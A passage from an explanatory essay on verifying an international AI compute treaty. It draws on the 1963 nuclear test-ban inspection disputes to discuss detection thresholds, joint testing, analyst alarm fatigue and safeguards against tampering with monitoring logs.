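Daley's main example is the nuclear test-ban talks of early 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States and the Soviet Union discussed inspections. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley writes that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. Inspections could also serve as cover for spying. The two sides had other disagreements, and the treaty they signed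 that year did not cover underground tests.

A hypothetical example shows why science could not settle the number of inspections. Suppose 50 tremors a year remained unexplained, and five of them were secret nuclear tests. If inspectors chose tremors at random, three inspections would have a 28% chance of reaching at least one test site, and seven would have a 55% chance. The calculation can't show whether a 28% chance is enough to deter testing, or whether the four extra inspections are worth the extra risk of spying.

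Daley thinks the problem could get worse with AI. A state that fears spying will provide less data, which leaves its rival less certain of its compliance. Opponents of the agreement can then use that uncertainty to demand stricter verification, which requires more access and increases the fear of spying. He expects some of these demands to be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements." Better analysis software may not help, because it can also extract more secrets from the same data.

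Still, the parties can narrow this kind of argument by agreeing on numbers after joint testing. Without test results, one side can assume that every disguise works perfectly and the other that none does. If both have watched the system catch 17 of 20 disguised runs, they have less room to disagree about what it can do, though they may still disagree about whether that is enough. A written limit also makes it obvious when someone demands a stricter standard after an awkward alarm.

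The nuclear test ban provides a precedent for testing first. Daley describes how the Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and trying out ideas that became part of the treaty's monitoring system. AI changes too fast to wait that long, so he wants short rounds of testing to begin before governments commit to positions. He also wants any new demand for access to be based on tested evidence.

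Daley is right that a test cannot determine the limit, so the parties should choose it after the first trials and before the first serious alarm, when neither side knows which of them a strict threshold will embarrass. They should also set a date to review it. If better algorithms let a state train a dangerous model with half the computation, a system that reliably detects runs of 450,000 chip-days may no longer be adequate, even if its error rates haven't changed.

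### Alarm fatigue and pressure on the analysts

A good threshold won't help if analysts stop taking the alarms seriously. In this example, they would handle about 1,800 repair cases a year, nearly all of them innocent, which is a far higher share than Axelsson thought operators would tolerate.

One remedy is to change the analysts' job to finding out what broke. Most cases then have an answer, and the work is useful even when nobody is cheating. But the analysts may accept the first plausible fault as the explanation, so a second team should recheck a random sample of closed cases, and the parties should track how many seeded violations the analysts dismiss.

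Finding enough good analysts may be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that international nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They add that the chemical weapons inspectorate loses experienced people because it limits employment to seven years. A short-staffed team will be more tempted to close cases without checking them properly.

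Some people will also want particular answers. An operator may hide faults to avoid a shutdown, and a government may want an alarm to disappear before a summit. Opponents of the treaty may describe 400 flags from one bad update as 400 violations. Several rules would make this harder:

- Both sides receive every alarm at the same moment, in the same words.
- Nobody can delete a log entry or change a threshold while a case is open.
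- Whoever closes a case signs a short explanation.
- The parties publish the yearly number of cases at each step next to the agreed allowance.

The verifier should also look into a month with too few flags. If the reference fleet raises only 400 flags in 30 days instead of the usual 600 or so, the operator may have improved its cooling, or someone may be removing flags before the verifier can count them.
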